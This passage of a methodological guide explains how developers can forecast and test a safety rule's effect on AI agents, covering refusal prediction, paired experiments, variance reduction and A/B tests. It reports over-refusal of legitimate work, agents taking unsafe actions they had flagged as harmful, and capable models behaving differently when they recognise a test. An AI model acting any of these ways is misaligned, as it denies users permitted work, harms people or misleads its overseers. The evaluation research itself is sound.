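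The study also tested what predicts a refusal. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a random refused request higher than a random answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A predictor based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, scored 0.827. One based on attack-related words and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, and the task category alone scored 0.569. To estimate which agents and tasks are close to the boundary, a developer would do better to compare the meaning of logged requests with examples of what the rule forbids than to search for keywords. If a filter has a deliberate safety margin, requests somewhat further from the boundary are also at risk of refusal.

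An exemption for authorised users may not protect them from refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, and 11.6% of requests that mentioned neither. When Campbell and colleagues removed the authorisation claims from the first group, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have treated such claims as signs of a trick.

### Language

The same safety text may have a different effect in another language. Fukui (2026) describes an extreme case, called "alignment backfire", in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*. Groups of ten simulated people, all played by Llama 3.3 70B, lived in a facility where the pressure on them became more coercive over 15 turns. In each group, none, two, five, eight or all ten received a safety text telling them to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. The text was always in English, but the conversation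 was in English or Japanese, with 15 runs of each combination. The outcome was an index of "collective pathology" based on keyword counts, which rises with sexual content and private monologue and falls with protective speech.

In English, giving the text to all ten agents lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations (Hedges' g) compared with giving it to none. In Japanese, it raised the index by 0.77 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.92). In an extension to 16 languages with the same model, the text lowered the index as expected in eight languages and raised it or had no effect in the other eight.

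Fukui then repeated the comparison with two other models.

| Model | English (g) | Japanese (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 | −0.14 |

Only Llama showed the Japanese reversal. The English effect had the same direction in all three models, although Qwen's was not clearly different from zero. The text reliably increased protective speech in Llama but not in the two added models, so it is unclear how it worked on them.

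Even the Llama result is weaker evidence of harm than its name suggests. The first study was exploratory, and all four of its hypotheses from a pilot failed. The index counts private monologue as a bad sign, and the Japanese agents with the safety text produced most of theirs when sexual themes first appeared. When the scenario reached forced intimacy, they refused 74% of the time, compared with 37% for their English counterparts. These findings give developers a good reason to forecast each combination of model and language separately, with a range wide enough to include no effect, rather than predict that safety rules will backfire in Japanese.

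### How deeply a model acts on safety text

If some models barely process safety text, a developer might be able to identify them from their internal activity. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, gave 17 open-weight models 100 general questions, with and without each of 20 short system prompts. They counted a network layer as changed if its activity in the two conditions had a similarity score below 0.95, where 1 means the same structure. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed 50.3% of the layers on average. Safety prompts changed 7.3%, about the same as near-empty prompts (4.9%).

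The share of changed layers, averaged over all 20 prompts, ranged from 3.6% in the smallest Qwen model to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. Models with more changed layers also varied their answers more from prompt to prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.761.

This does not establish that safety text has little effect on behaviour. The questions covered general facts, reasoning and writing, so exposure was probably very low and the safety prompts had little to act on. The range was also much narrower for safety prompts alone, from 1.4% to 9.1% in the six models with separate figures. The measure cannot predict the direction of an effect, because a prompt telling the model it had no restrictions produced almost the same pattern across layers as the safety prompts. At most, it could help rank open-weight models by how strongly they respond to system prompts in general. Usama and Chang did not test whether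 it predicts compliance with a safety rule.

### Asking for a judgement or an action

Showing a model the new rule and asking whether it would block an action is an easy way to estimate the chance of a change, but it can be very misleading. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 300 pairs of situations that differ in one fact, which determines whether the same proposed action is safe. They asked six models either to judge the action or to choose their next action. Sensitivity is how many percentage points more often a model blocks the action, or does not choose it, when it is unsafe than when it is safe. In a quarter of the pairs, the fact was whether an explicit rule permitted the action. These pairs are the most similar to a rule change.

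| Model | All facts: verdict | All facts: next action | Explicit rule: verdict | Explicit rule: next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 pp | 42.0 pp | 94.5 pp | 79.6 pp |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 pp | 40.1 pp | 93.7 pp | 73.8 pp |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 pp | 37.7 pp | 86.7 pp | 78.7 pp |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 pp | 19.6 pp | 83.7 pp | 54.7 pp |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 pp | 10.8 pp | 88.3 pp | 5.8 pp |
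| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 pp | 1.7 pp | 87.2 pp | 4.4 pp |

An explicit rule strongly changes the verdicts of all six models but barely changes the actions of two of them. GLM's verdict was "block" in 59.4% of all unsafe cases, but it still chose the unsafe action in 98.3% of them.

In a third version, the model could only take the proposed action or stop. Across the 24 combinations of model and type of fact, the rank correlation between verdicts and this restricted choice was 0.817. The correlation between verdicts and a free choice of next action was only 0.470. A forecast based on verdicts would therefore be wrong about the size of many effects and about their order. Giving the agent a sample of real situations with its normal tools and recording what it does produces a better estimate.

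Chen and colleagues recorded only the first action, but the gap also appears in complete tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that agents often went ahead in full runs, although they flagged the harm when asked about the decisive screens. In more than 80% of the runs in which one DeepSeek model went ahead, it had already stated the conflict in its reasoning. The same warning stopped agents far more often when it appeared in the user's instruction than when it appeared on a screen.

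### Long tasks

Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. A filter that wrongly blocks each request with an independent probability of 0.5% will interrupt 4.9% of ten-request chats (1 − 0.995¹⁰) but 63% of 200-step agent runs (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

However, real blocks tend to cluster by topic. In the network-defence study, the models refused an average of 32.7% of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request, compared with 12.3% of those closest to an answered one. In the table, the overall block rate stays at 0.5% and only the spread of the blocks changes.

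| Chance of a block per request | Chats of 10 requests hit | Runs of 200 steps hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% in every task | 4.9% | 63% |
| 4.1% in a tenth of tasks, 0.1% in the rest | 4.3% | 26% |
| 25% in a fiftieth of tasks, none in the rest | 1.9% | 2% |

Clustering lowers the share of tasks that meet any blocks, but in the last row the affected 2% of long runs meet about 50 blocks each. If an agent can work around nine blocks in ten, 9.5% of long runs fail when blocks are independent and only 2% fail when they are clustered. However, the agent has only about a 0.5% chance of getting past all 50 blocks, so nearly all the runs on the affected subject fail.

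The risk can also change over the course of a run. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household robots, found that 88% of safe refusals came at the first call to the model, before the robot's arm moved. If refusals depend on the opening instruction, a longer task adds little risk. But *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), which tested agents that operate phones, found markedly higher refusal rates over whole misuse tasks than at the first step. Before applying the formula, a developer should check the logs to see at which steps refusals and blocks occur.

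### Scoring the forecast

A forecast is only useful as a test if the developer writes it down before seeing any results. For each group, it should state the outcome, the direction and size of the effect, and a range. The developer can then compare it with a naive forecast that every group gets the average effect. A simple measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecasts and results:

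Skill = 1 − MSE of the forecast / MSE of the naive forecast

A skill of 1 means the forecast was perfect, 0 means it was no better than the naive forecast, and a negative number means it was worse. Suppose the developer forecasts how the approval rule will change each agent's rate of finishing on time, then runs a test. The numbers are again invented.

| Agent | Forecast | Result | Naive forecast |
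|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | −1 pp | 0 pp | −5 pp |
| Invoicing | −2 pp | −4 pp | −5 pp |
| Programming | −6 pp | −5 pp | −5 pp |
| Overnight reports | −20 pp | −11 pp | −5 pp |

The forecast puts all four agents in the right order, but its mean squared error is about 22, compared with 16 for the naive forecast, so its skill is −0.4. The naive forecast has an advantage here because it uses an average that nobody knew in advance. Nearly all of the developer's error comes from overestimating the overnight agent's loss. If the developer had moved each forecast halfway toward the mean of the four beforehand, the error would have been about 7 and the skill 0.57. Scoring the order and the sizes separately is useful because the right order is enough to decide which agents to test first.

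Chance variation adds to both errors. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents organise scattered information, compared a model at medium and high effort and found that results on individual tasks changed no more than they did between identical runs at medium effort. In such a case, scoring a forecast task by task would mostly measure noise, so the developer should score groups of tasks or repeat each run many times.

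### How accurate forecasts have been

Researchers can predict fairly well which tasks agents will find difficult. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) predicted success on programming tasks with an AUC of 0.863 and explained 41% of the variation in success rates. But this required details of the code repository and the correct solution, which a developer does not have for new work. Features of the prompt alone explained only 2.5% of the variation. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) also found that using the repository, tests and solution together improved predictions substantially over using the problem statement alone.

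These studies predict baseline rates, not the effects of a rule change. A task can be hard under both rules, in which case the effect is zero. The predictions help find floors and ceilings, but they do not give the chance that a result will change.

The best evidence on forecasting effects comes from experiments on people. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the plans of economics studies and compared their forecasts with results published after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, in squared standard deviations of the outcome. Always predicting zero gave an error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers gave 0.035. The second baseline is close to the naive forecast above and implies a skill of about 0.39. The model's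 forecasts were slightly too extreme, with results rising by only 0.86 for each increase of 1 in the forecast. Its uncertainty ranges were roughly calibrated, and longer study plans went with better forecasts. The questions included effects in subgroups, but the scores don't separate these from average effects.

Other studies give more reason for caution. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated the participants in three foreign-policy experiments. The simulations got the direction of the effects right but could get their size wrong. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) also warns that models may exaggerate effects, and that good accuracy across many studies is weak evidence of accuracy in a single trial. Realistic answers from simulated participants don't show that a model can estimate effects either, according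 to *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026).

None of these studies forecast how a safety rule would affect different agents, and Gringras's predictions failed in a paired experiment on agents, which the next section describes. A developer should therefore not keep or withdraw a rule based on a forecast. Forecasts are mainly useful for deciding where to collect data. In the invented example, an ordinary sample of tasks might include few overnight reports, and the forecast is the reason to run more of them.

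## Running the same agents on the same tasks under both rules

The direct way to test a forecast is a paired experiment, where the same agent configurations do the same tasks under the old rule and the new one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind, though it changed the scaffold, not a safety rule. Six models answered the same questions directly and inside three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored answers. Several things went wrong in the experiment that a developer running a similar one would have to check for.

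### Setting up the experiment

The developer first holds everything constant except the rule: the model version, the rest of the prompt, the tools, the scaffold and the sampling settings. The developer should check the logs to confirm that the runs used this setup. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers recorded under Gemini 3 Pro because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. The developer should also use the logs to check that the rule reached every call to the model, because some scaffolds use their own system prompt for certain steps. One of Gringras's scaffolds did so when splitting a question into parts, so a safety rule in the main system prompt would have been missing from that step.

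Most of the tasks should be a random sample of real use, run in a copy of the environment so that no agent emails a real customer. The developer then adds rare, high-stakes tasks and extra tasks from the groups identified in the forecast. To keep these additions from distorting the overall average, the developer weights each task by its group's share of real use divided by its share of the sample. If overnight reports make up 2% of real tasks but 25% of the sample, each report gets a weight of 0.08 and each of the other tasks gets 1.31.

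Keeping only the tasks that an agent completed under the old rule biases the comparison against the new rule. In the experiment on outdated observations, Xiao and colleagues first analysed 93 tasks that the agent had completed in its original run. When the observation was correct, the extra query lowered success on these tasks by 6.5 percentage points. The run without the query repeated the original success, so the query could not improve the result. Including the 13 tasks that the agent had originally failed reduced the loss to 3.8 points. The bias is worse for agents whose results vary by chance. If an agent completes each task 80% of the time and the developer keeps only its successful runs as the old-rule results, a new rule with no effect will appear to lower success by 20 points.

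The developer then runs each task several times under each rule, alternating between the rules so that any change in a hosted service affects both equally. The developer should hide which rule applied from the person or model scoring the runs. They can remove the system prompt and any mention of the rule from the transcripts, though the style of a refusal may still reveal which rule applied.

The scoring method needs as much checking as the agents. Gringras found that a keyword-based refusal detector would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. One change in DeepSeek's behaviour was −14.2 points when scored by keyword and +3.6 points when scored by a language model. In a side test, a script that searched for a capital letter as the answer sometimes mistook the pronoun "I" for one. Fixing the script cut the gap between two agent frameworks from 48 points to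 15.

The developer also has to decide beforehand how to count runs that crash or give no readable answer, because the new rule may cause these failures. In one scaffold, Gemini's multiple-choice score fell by 1.6 points when Gringras counted unreadable answers as failures, but rose by 0.6 points when Gringras excluded them.

### Why pairing reduces noise

The developer takes the difference in success rate within each task, then the weighted mean of these differences. If the two rules were tested on different tasks, one might get easier tasks by luck. With the same tasks under both rules, differences in difficulty cancel. For one run under each rule:

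Var[Y(1) − Y(0)] = Var[Y(1)] + Var[Y(0)] − 2 Cov[Y(1), Y(0)]

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the same tasks tend to succeed under both rules. Suppose an agent completes half of its tasks 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time, and the rule has no effect. The variance of the difference is 0.48 if the two runs use different random tasks and 0.235 if they use the same task. The paired experiment therefore needs about half as many runs for the same precision.

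Pairing made Gringras's estimates more precise. One scaffold lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.2 to −0.2. An analysis that ignored the pairing gave −1.7 to +0.2, which includes zero. For the scaffold with the largest effect, pairing narrowed the interval much less, from 2.0 points wide to 1.7, probably because that scaffold changed many more answers, so the two answers to each question were less correlated.

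### Repeated runs are not extra tasks

Running one task ten times tells us a lot about that task but little about the others. With n tasks and k runs of each task under each rule, the standard error of the average effect is:

SE = √[(τ² + 2σ²/k) / n]

Here τ² is the variance of the rule's true effect from task to task, and σ² is the average chance variance of a single run. More runs per task shrink only the second term. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 20 points and the chance variance is the same as in the example above (2σ² = 0.235). Each of these designs uses 1,000 runs per rule:

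| Design | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 1.7 pp |
| 200 tasks, 5 runs each | 2.1 pp |
| 50 tasks, 20 runs each | 3.2 pp |

An analyst who treated the 1,000 pairs in the last design as independent would report a standard error of 1.7 points, about half the true figure, and find many effects that do not exist.

A cluster bootstrap avoids this error. It draws whole tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each task together, recalculates the effect, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Gringras used this method, as did Xiao and colleagues. Tasks from the same codebase or customer may also resemble each other, in which case the developer should draw whole codebases or customers instead of individual tasks.

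If new tasks are cheap, money is better spent on adding tasks than on repeating runs. Finding out which tasks the rule harms still requires repeated runs, which is expensive. For a task with an 80% success rate, even 20 runs under each rule leave a standard error of about 13 percentage points on the difference in success rate.

### Branching from a saved state

An agent may work for an hour before it reaches a situation where the rule applies. Instead of repeating that hour for every run, the developer can save the agent's state just before that point and continue from there under both rules. *CHILL-Harness* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure for a system that learns when to change an agent's plan during a task.

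The checkpoint must contain the agent's context and recent memory, the state of the environment and tools, any files produced so far, and progress on the task. The software restores it as two isolated branches, one that continues as before and one that makes the change. Both use the same model, tools, time limit and scoring. Their later randomness may be shared or independent, as long as it does not depend on which branch made the change. The estimated effect is the average difference over K pairs of replays.

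This estimate is unbiased if the checkpoint includes everything that affects the outcome and the branches cannot interfere with each other. The developer must also fix the number of replays, and the reasons for excluding one, before seeing any results. Fu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ζ, the error is no larger than:

R √(2 ln(2M/ζ) / K)

R is the range of the outcome, which is 1 for success or failure, and M is the number of alternatives compared with the original. For one alternative, about 740 pairs are enough to keep the error below 10 percentage points with 95% probability, even in the worst case. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time on both branches, the usual normal approximation gives about 120 pairs.

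Replay measures the effect of switching rules at the checkpoint. For a filter or permission that does nothing until then, the effect should be the same as if the rule had been there from the start, unless the agent knows about it and plans around it. A sentence in the system prompt is present from the first step and may change the agent's whole approach, so for prompt edits the developer should also run some tasks from the beginning. Replays can also fail for technical reasons. In one part of Xiao and colleagues' study, only 67 of 74 tasks passed the checks for a valid comparison.

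### Sharing random numbers between the two runs

Part of the remaining noise arises because language models usually draw each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a set of probabilities. Engineers who simulate factories and call centres face a similar problem and often test competing designs with the same random numbers. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) calls this probably the most commonly used way to reduce variance in simulations.

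*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. In a common sampling method, the software adds a random number to the log-probability of each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. If two runs share the random numbers, they pick the same token whenever their probabilities are the same, and often when they are close. Giving both runs the same random seed can be enough to do this. Across several benchmarks, sharing the random numbers reduced the number of samples needed to compare models by up to 75%. It does not bias the average effect, because each run on its own is as random as before.

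The number of runs saved depends on how strongly the outcomes under the two rules are correlated. Suppose an agent completes a task 80% of the time under either rule. The difference between two independent runs, one under each rule, has a variance of 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. If shared random numbers produce a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 0.16, and half as many runs give the same precision.

A rule change should suit this method well. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared different models and had to assume a shared token vocabulary, which one model with two prompts always has. They expect the largest savings for similar models, and a model with one extra sentence in its prompt is often very similar to the original. But they tested benchmark questions, not long agent tasks. Once two runs differ in their words or tool calls, their shared random numbers apply to different texts, so the benefit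 probably fades.

Shared random numbers have no effect if the model always picks its most likely token, as *Cord* (2026) notes, and some hosted services do not let users fix the seed. They can also increase the variance if the outcomes are negatively correlated. The only way to check is to repeat some runs without them. When they work, they can also reduce the amount of scoring. According to *Scoring What Matters* (2026), identical answers need no score when the aim is only to measure a difference, because they contribute zero to it.

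### A harmless rewording as a control

Adding a safety sentence changes a prompt's length and wording as well as its meaning, and all three can affect a model's output. In *Compared to What?*, researchers changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed almost as many answers (14.1%), so the 14.9% figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

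The rewording should be about as large as the real edit. In one study, paraphrasing 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions changed 6% of a small Llama model's answers to one question about treatment, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. The researchers then re-examined an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style, this time with paraphrases of matching size for comparison. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a clear effect, all from adding emotional language and all in the smaller of two models.

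Running the unchanged prompt several times is not a sufficient control. In the same data, 14 of 24 comparisons showed a larger change than repeated runs did, but in 12 of those 14, the change was not clearly different from the one caused by a paraphrase. Comparing against a paraphrase can still reveal strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, changing the patient's gender reversed 87% of the small model's answers.

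For a safety rule, the developer can add a third version of the prompt, with a harmless sentence of the same length in the same place, and compare all three. Suppose results differ in 12% of tasks between two runs of the old prompt, in 15% between the old prompt and the harmless version, and in 18% between the old prompt and the new rule. Most of the changes under the new rule would probably have happened with any edit. Several harmless versions are better than one, since a single version may be unusually disruptive. A permission or filter enforced by software doesn't need this control unless the prompt changes too.

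The control tests whether the rule's meaning caused the change in success. If a new prompt lowers success by 5 points and a paraphrase meant to be harmless does the same, the rule's meaning probably didn't cause the drop, and a different wording might avoid it. Users still lose 5 points, so the developer should not ship the prompt as it is. A paraphrase can also change the meaning by accident, which makes the test too strict, so a rule that lowers success no more than the paraphrase does may still have a small effect of its own.

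### How many tasks the experiment needs

Differences between groups require far more data than the average effect. Let s be the standard deviation of the differences within tasks and N the number of tasks. The standard error of the average effect is s/√N. If we split the tasks into two equal groups of N/2, each group's effect has a standard error of s/√(N/2), or √2 times as much. The variances of the two estimates add up when we subtract one from the other:

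SE(difference between groups) = √(2s²/N + 2s²/N) = 2s/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes 4 times as many tasks as detecting the average effect itself. Detecting an interaction half as large takes 16 times as many.

Detecting an average effect of size δ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level requires N = 7.85 s²/δ² tasks. The table assumes one independent run under each rule and success rates near 80%, so s² = 0.32.

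| What the experiment should detect | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Average loss of 5 pp | 1,000 |
| Loss of 7.5 pp in one group and 2.5 pp in the other | 4,000 |
| Loss of 6.25 pp in one group and 3.75 pp in the other | 16,000 |

Unequal groups require more tasks. If one group makes up a share q of the sample, the multiplier of 4 becomes 1/[q(1 − q)]. For a group with 5% of the tasks, the multiplier is 21, so detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 21,000 tasks. Adding tasks from that group until it makes up half of the sample reduces the number needed to 4,000, which is the main reason to sample rare tasks on purpose.

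Severe harm takes far fewer tasks to detect. If the small group loses 40 points more than the rest, about 330 tasks would be enough even without extra sampling, although only 17 of them would come from the group and the formula is rough at such small numbers. An experiment of ordinary size can therefore find a group that the rule severely harms, but it usually gives little evidence about whether one group loses slightly more than another.

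Gringras planned for 500 questions per model, benchmark and configuration. This gave an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5.8 points from a score of 90% in a single model. Two models' drops would have to differ by about √2 times as much, or 8 points, for the same chance of detecting the difference.

### Showing that an effect is small

Developers often want to show that a rule does no harm, and an equivalence test can do this. A result that is not statistically significant is not enough, because an experiment with ten tasks would rarely detect an effect even if there was one. For an equivalence test, the developer first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would not matter in practice. The test must then rule out both losses and gains larger than the margin. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin on either side of zero.

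Gringras chose a margin of 2 points in advance, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Under the same assumptions as the table above, an experiment would need about 6,900 tasks for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points when the true effect is zero. To show equivalence separately for each of ten groups, the developer would need about 6,900 tasks per group.

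In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the model may then revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results. Overall, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points. Both effects were statistically distinguishable from zero but equivalent to no effect within the margin. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

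The results for each benchmark are less reassuring. An asterisk marks equivalence within 2 points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias (BBQ) | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Correct refusal and compliance (XSTest and OR-Bench) | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |

The multi-agent scaffold passed the overall test because gains on sycophancy and truthfulness partly offset its large loss on bias questions. Only 4 of the 12 separate results were equivalent. A developer has to test each group separately to claim that a rule is harmless for all of them.

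### How the models differed

The differences between models were even larger. The sycophancy questions describe a person with certain opinions, and the score is how often the model avoids simply agreeing. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. Both models answered the same questions, and their changes differ by 35.6 points, which is about nine standard errors even if we ignore the pairing. The average over five models moved by less than half a point.

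Part of the harm from map-reduce may have come from the test format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, but when the model split up a question, the answer options almost never reached the steps that worked on the parts. In a sample of 150 questions, option labels appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in no more than 5 of the inputs to any later working step. Only the final step received the options again. Gringras then added the options to every working step and retested five models on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama. The new version also changed the workers' instructions, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of losing the options from the effect of worse reasoning.

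A second experiment is closer to a change in a safety prompt. Each of six models answered 300 bias questions directly and through a chain of four calls. The chain stayed the same length while its instructions to review the answer for bias became stronger. With minimal instructions, the chain changed each model's accuracy by less than 4 points. With the strongest instructions, accuracy fell in all six models. A similar instruction to look for misconceptions raised accuracy on the truthfulness questions.

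| Model | Map-reduce, all benchmarks | Strong bias review, bias questions | Strong misconception review, truthfulness questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 pp | −2.3 pp | +0.4 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 pp | −12.3 pp | +12.0 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 pp | −13.0 pp | +3.0 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 pp | −22.0 pp | +6.3 pp |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 pp | −4.0 pp | +4.3 pp |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 pp | −4.3 pp | +18.7 pp |

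Most of the loss on bias questions came from those where the text gave a clear answer, on which the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The models became too cautious to give answers stated in the passage, much as a safety rule can lead an agent to refuse legitimate work. Floor and ceiling effects explain some of the variation between models. Opus already scored 98.3% on the truthfulness questions and had almost no room to improve, while Llama started at 69.0%. These effects do not explain why Mistral lost 22 points on the bias questions while Llama, which started from a similar score, lost 4. These comparisons are descriptive, because Gringras did not apply the statistical tests planned for them.

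### The failed predictions

Gringras registered four predictions about the direction of effects on particular benchmarks, and only one came true. The multi-agent scaffold reduced sycophancy by 2.1 points, as predicted. The prediction that scaffolds would lead models to choose "unknown" more often on ambiguous bias questions held for the multi-agent scaffold but not for ReAct. Gringras predicted that the critic would make models refuse more harmless requests, but the rate rose only from 30.9% to 32.0%, which may be chance. The truthfulness questions showed the largest effect in the study, where Gringras had predicted none. Gringras also expected safety to decline steadily as scaffolds became more complex, but it barely changed until map-reduce, where it dropped.

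These predictions were reasonable, and they were about averages over models, which should be easier to predict than the effect on each model. They were wrong partly because nobody foresaw that a scaffold would remove the answer options.

The October 2026 version of the paper also changed the analysis and revised several preliminary results from *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier forum post about the study. The reported gap between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the bias questions fell from 16.2 points to 4.8. Removing answers from the wrong Gemini model raised the share of non-sycophantic answers without a scaffold from 29.2% to 33.8%. The paper no longer supports the post's finding that the multi-agent scaffold reduced refusals of harmless requests. The 7.3-point loss under map-reduce and the opposite results for Opus and Llama did not change.

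### What carries over to a safety rule

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to a rule change. A scaffold changes how often the software calls the model and what information each call receives, whereas a new line in a system prompt usually changes neither. The scaffolds were also simple, without outside search or other features of commercial products, and ReAct used a tool in only about a quarter of its runs. The outcomes were answers to mostly multiple-choice questions, not completed tasks. The GAP benchmark is closer to a real rule change because it added a safety text and recorded tool calls.

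Gringras also notes that Opus, one of the models tested, helped build the testing software, and that an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Without Opus, the loss under map-reduce is 5.6 points, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. The study covers bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, but not dangerous capabilities or deception. The main experiment ran each model only once per question and configuration, so it cannot show how many answers would have changed on a repeat run with the same configuration. On a control set of factual questions, map-reduce switched 30.9% of answers between correct and incorrect, some of them surely by chance, but moved the average by only 0.8 points.

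A model's response to one change was a poor guide to its response to another, which is the result most relevant to safety rules. Opus, for example, lost the most under map-reduce and the least from the bias instructions. A developer therefore cannot test a few edits, label some models as sensitive, and test only those models on the next rule. Each important configuration needs its own test with the exact text of the rule.

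Even a well-run paired experiment takes place in a test environment, and Gringras notes that the most capable models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. An agent that behaves more carefully in tests may do so under both rules, and the measured difference between the rules could then be smaller or larger than in real use. Neither pairing nor more runs removes this problem.

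## Testing the rule on live traffic with an A/B test

An A/B test avoids the artificial setting because the agents do real work for real users. The sessions under the old rule form one arm of the test, and the sessions under the new rule form the other. Each session is in only one arm, so the developer loses the precision of pairing.

Live traffic also includes things that test tasks leave out. The developer can measure actual exposure instead of estimating it from old logs, and can see how people react to a block. Some rephrase the request and get through a minute later, while others abandon the task or stop using the product. Some people use agents for rare kinds of work that the test writers didn't think of.

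The two arms of an A/B test should differ only in the rule. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports a live test, with nearly two million visitors, of a sales agent on Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping service. The new version led to more product-page views per visitor. But the two arms ran systems that differed in several parts, including the model and the scaffold, so the test can't show which part helped.

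### Choosing what to randomise

Randomising individual requests gives the largest number of units, but the results are misleading when people retry. Suppose the new rule always blocks a certain task, and a user tries it three times. After a full launch, all three attempts fail. If a coin toss assigns each request to an arm of the test, at least one attempt gets through 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), so the test misses most of the lost work. An action may also be allowed at one step of an agent's task and forbidden at the next.

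Randomising sessions keeps the rule constant within a task, but a blocked user can open a new session and be assigned to the other arm. Randomising users prevents this, and Taobao Live kept each visitor in the same arm throughout its test. If colleagues share agents or files, the developer has to randomise whole organisations. There are fewer organisations than users, and one large customer can dominate an arm.

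Randomising larger units takes more data because sessions from the same user or organisation resemble each other. If each unit contributes m sessions and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many sessions as it would if the sessions were independent. With 50 sessions per organisation and a correlation of 0.05, that is 3.45 times. A sensible choice is the smallest unit that contains most of the retries and shared work.

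### When agents affect one another

An A/B test normally assumes that the rule given to one unit does not change another unit's outcome. When it does, this is called interference. Agents that share a codebase, a market or a conversation can easily affect one another, and the group under the old rule then no longer shows what would happen without the new rule.

Suppose a new rule makes programming agents wait for a person's approval before merging changes into a shared codebase. Using invented figures, say that waiting lowers an agent's own success rate by 4 percentage points. Unmerged changes also leave the other agents working on outdated code, which lowers every agent's success rate by up to 6 points, in proportion to the share of agents under the new rule.

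| Share of agents under the new rule | Success of old-rule agents | Success of new-rule agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | |
| Half | 77% | 73% |
| All | | 70% |

A full launch would cause a loss of 10 points, but a test with half of the agents in each arm shows a loss of only 4. The outdated code harms both arms equally, so that part of the harm cancels when the developer subtracts one arm's result from the other's.

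Interference can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose 200 agents compete for 100 appointments, and a new rule slows them down by making them check every booking twice. If all the agents follow the same rule, old or new, they fill the 100 appointments and half of them succeed. If the test assigns 100 agents to each rule, the faster agents under the old rule might take 60 appointments and leave 40 for the others. The test would then show a success rate 20 percentage points lower under the new rule, even though switching every agent to that rule wouldn't change the success rate.

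In a shared conversation, a new-rule agent might refuse a step and pass it to an old-rule agent, which carries it out. The rule would then seem to block no work and prevent no violations.

One remedy is to assign the same rule to all agents in a cluster whose members affect one another. In the example, if the developer puts half of the codebases under the new rule and half under the old one, the success rates are 70% and 80%, and the test measures the full 10-point loss. This works only if agents rarely cross from one cluster to another. It also leaves few independent units, even when each codebase produces thousands of sessions.

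If all the agents share one market, there are no separate clusters to assign. The developer can instead switch all the agents between the old and new rules from one time period to the next, a design called a switchback. The order should be random so that the new rule doesn't always fall at the same times, such as weekday mornings. Unlike a single before-and-after comparison, which the next section covers, a switchback changes the rule many times.

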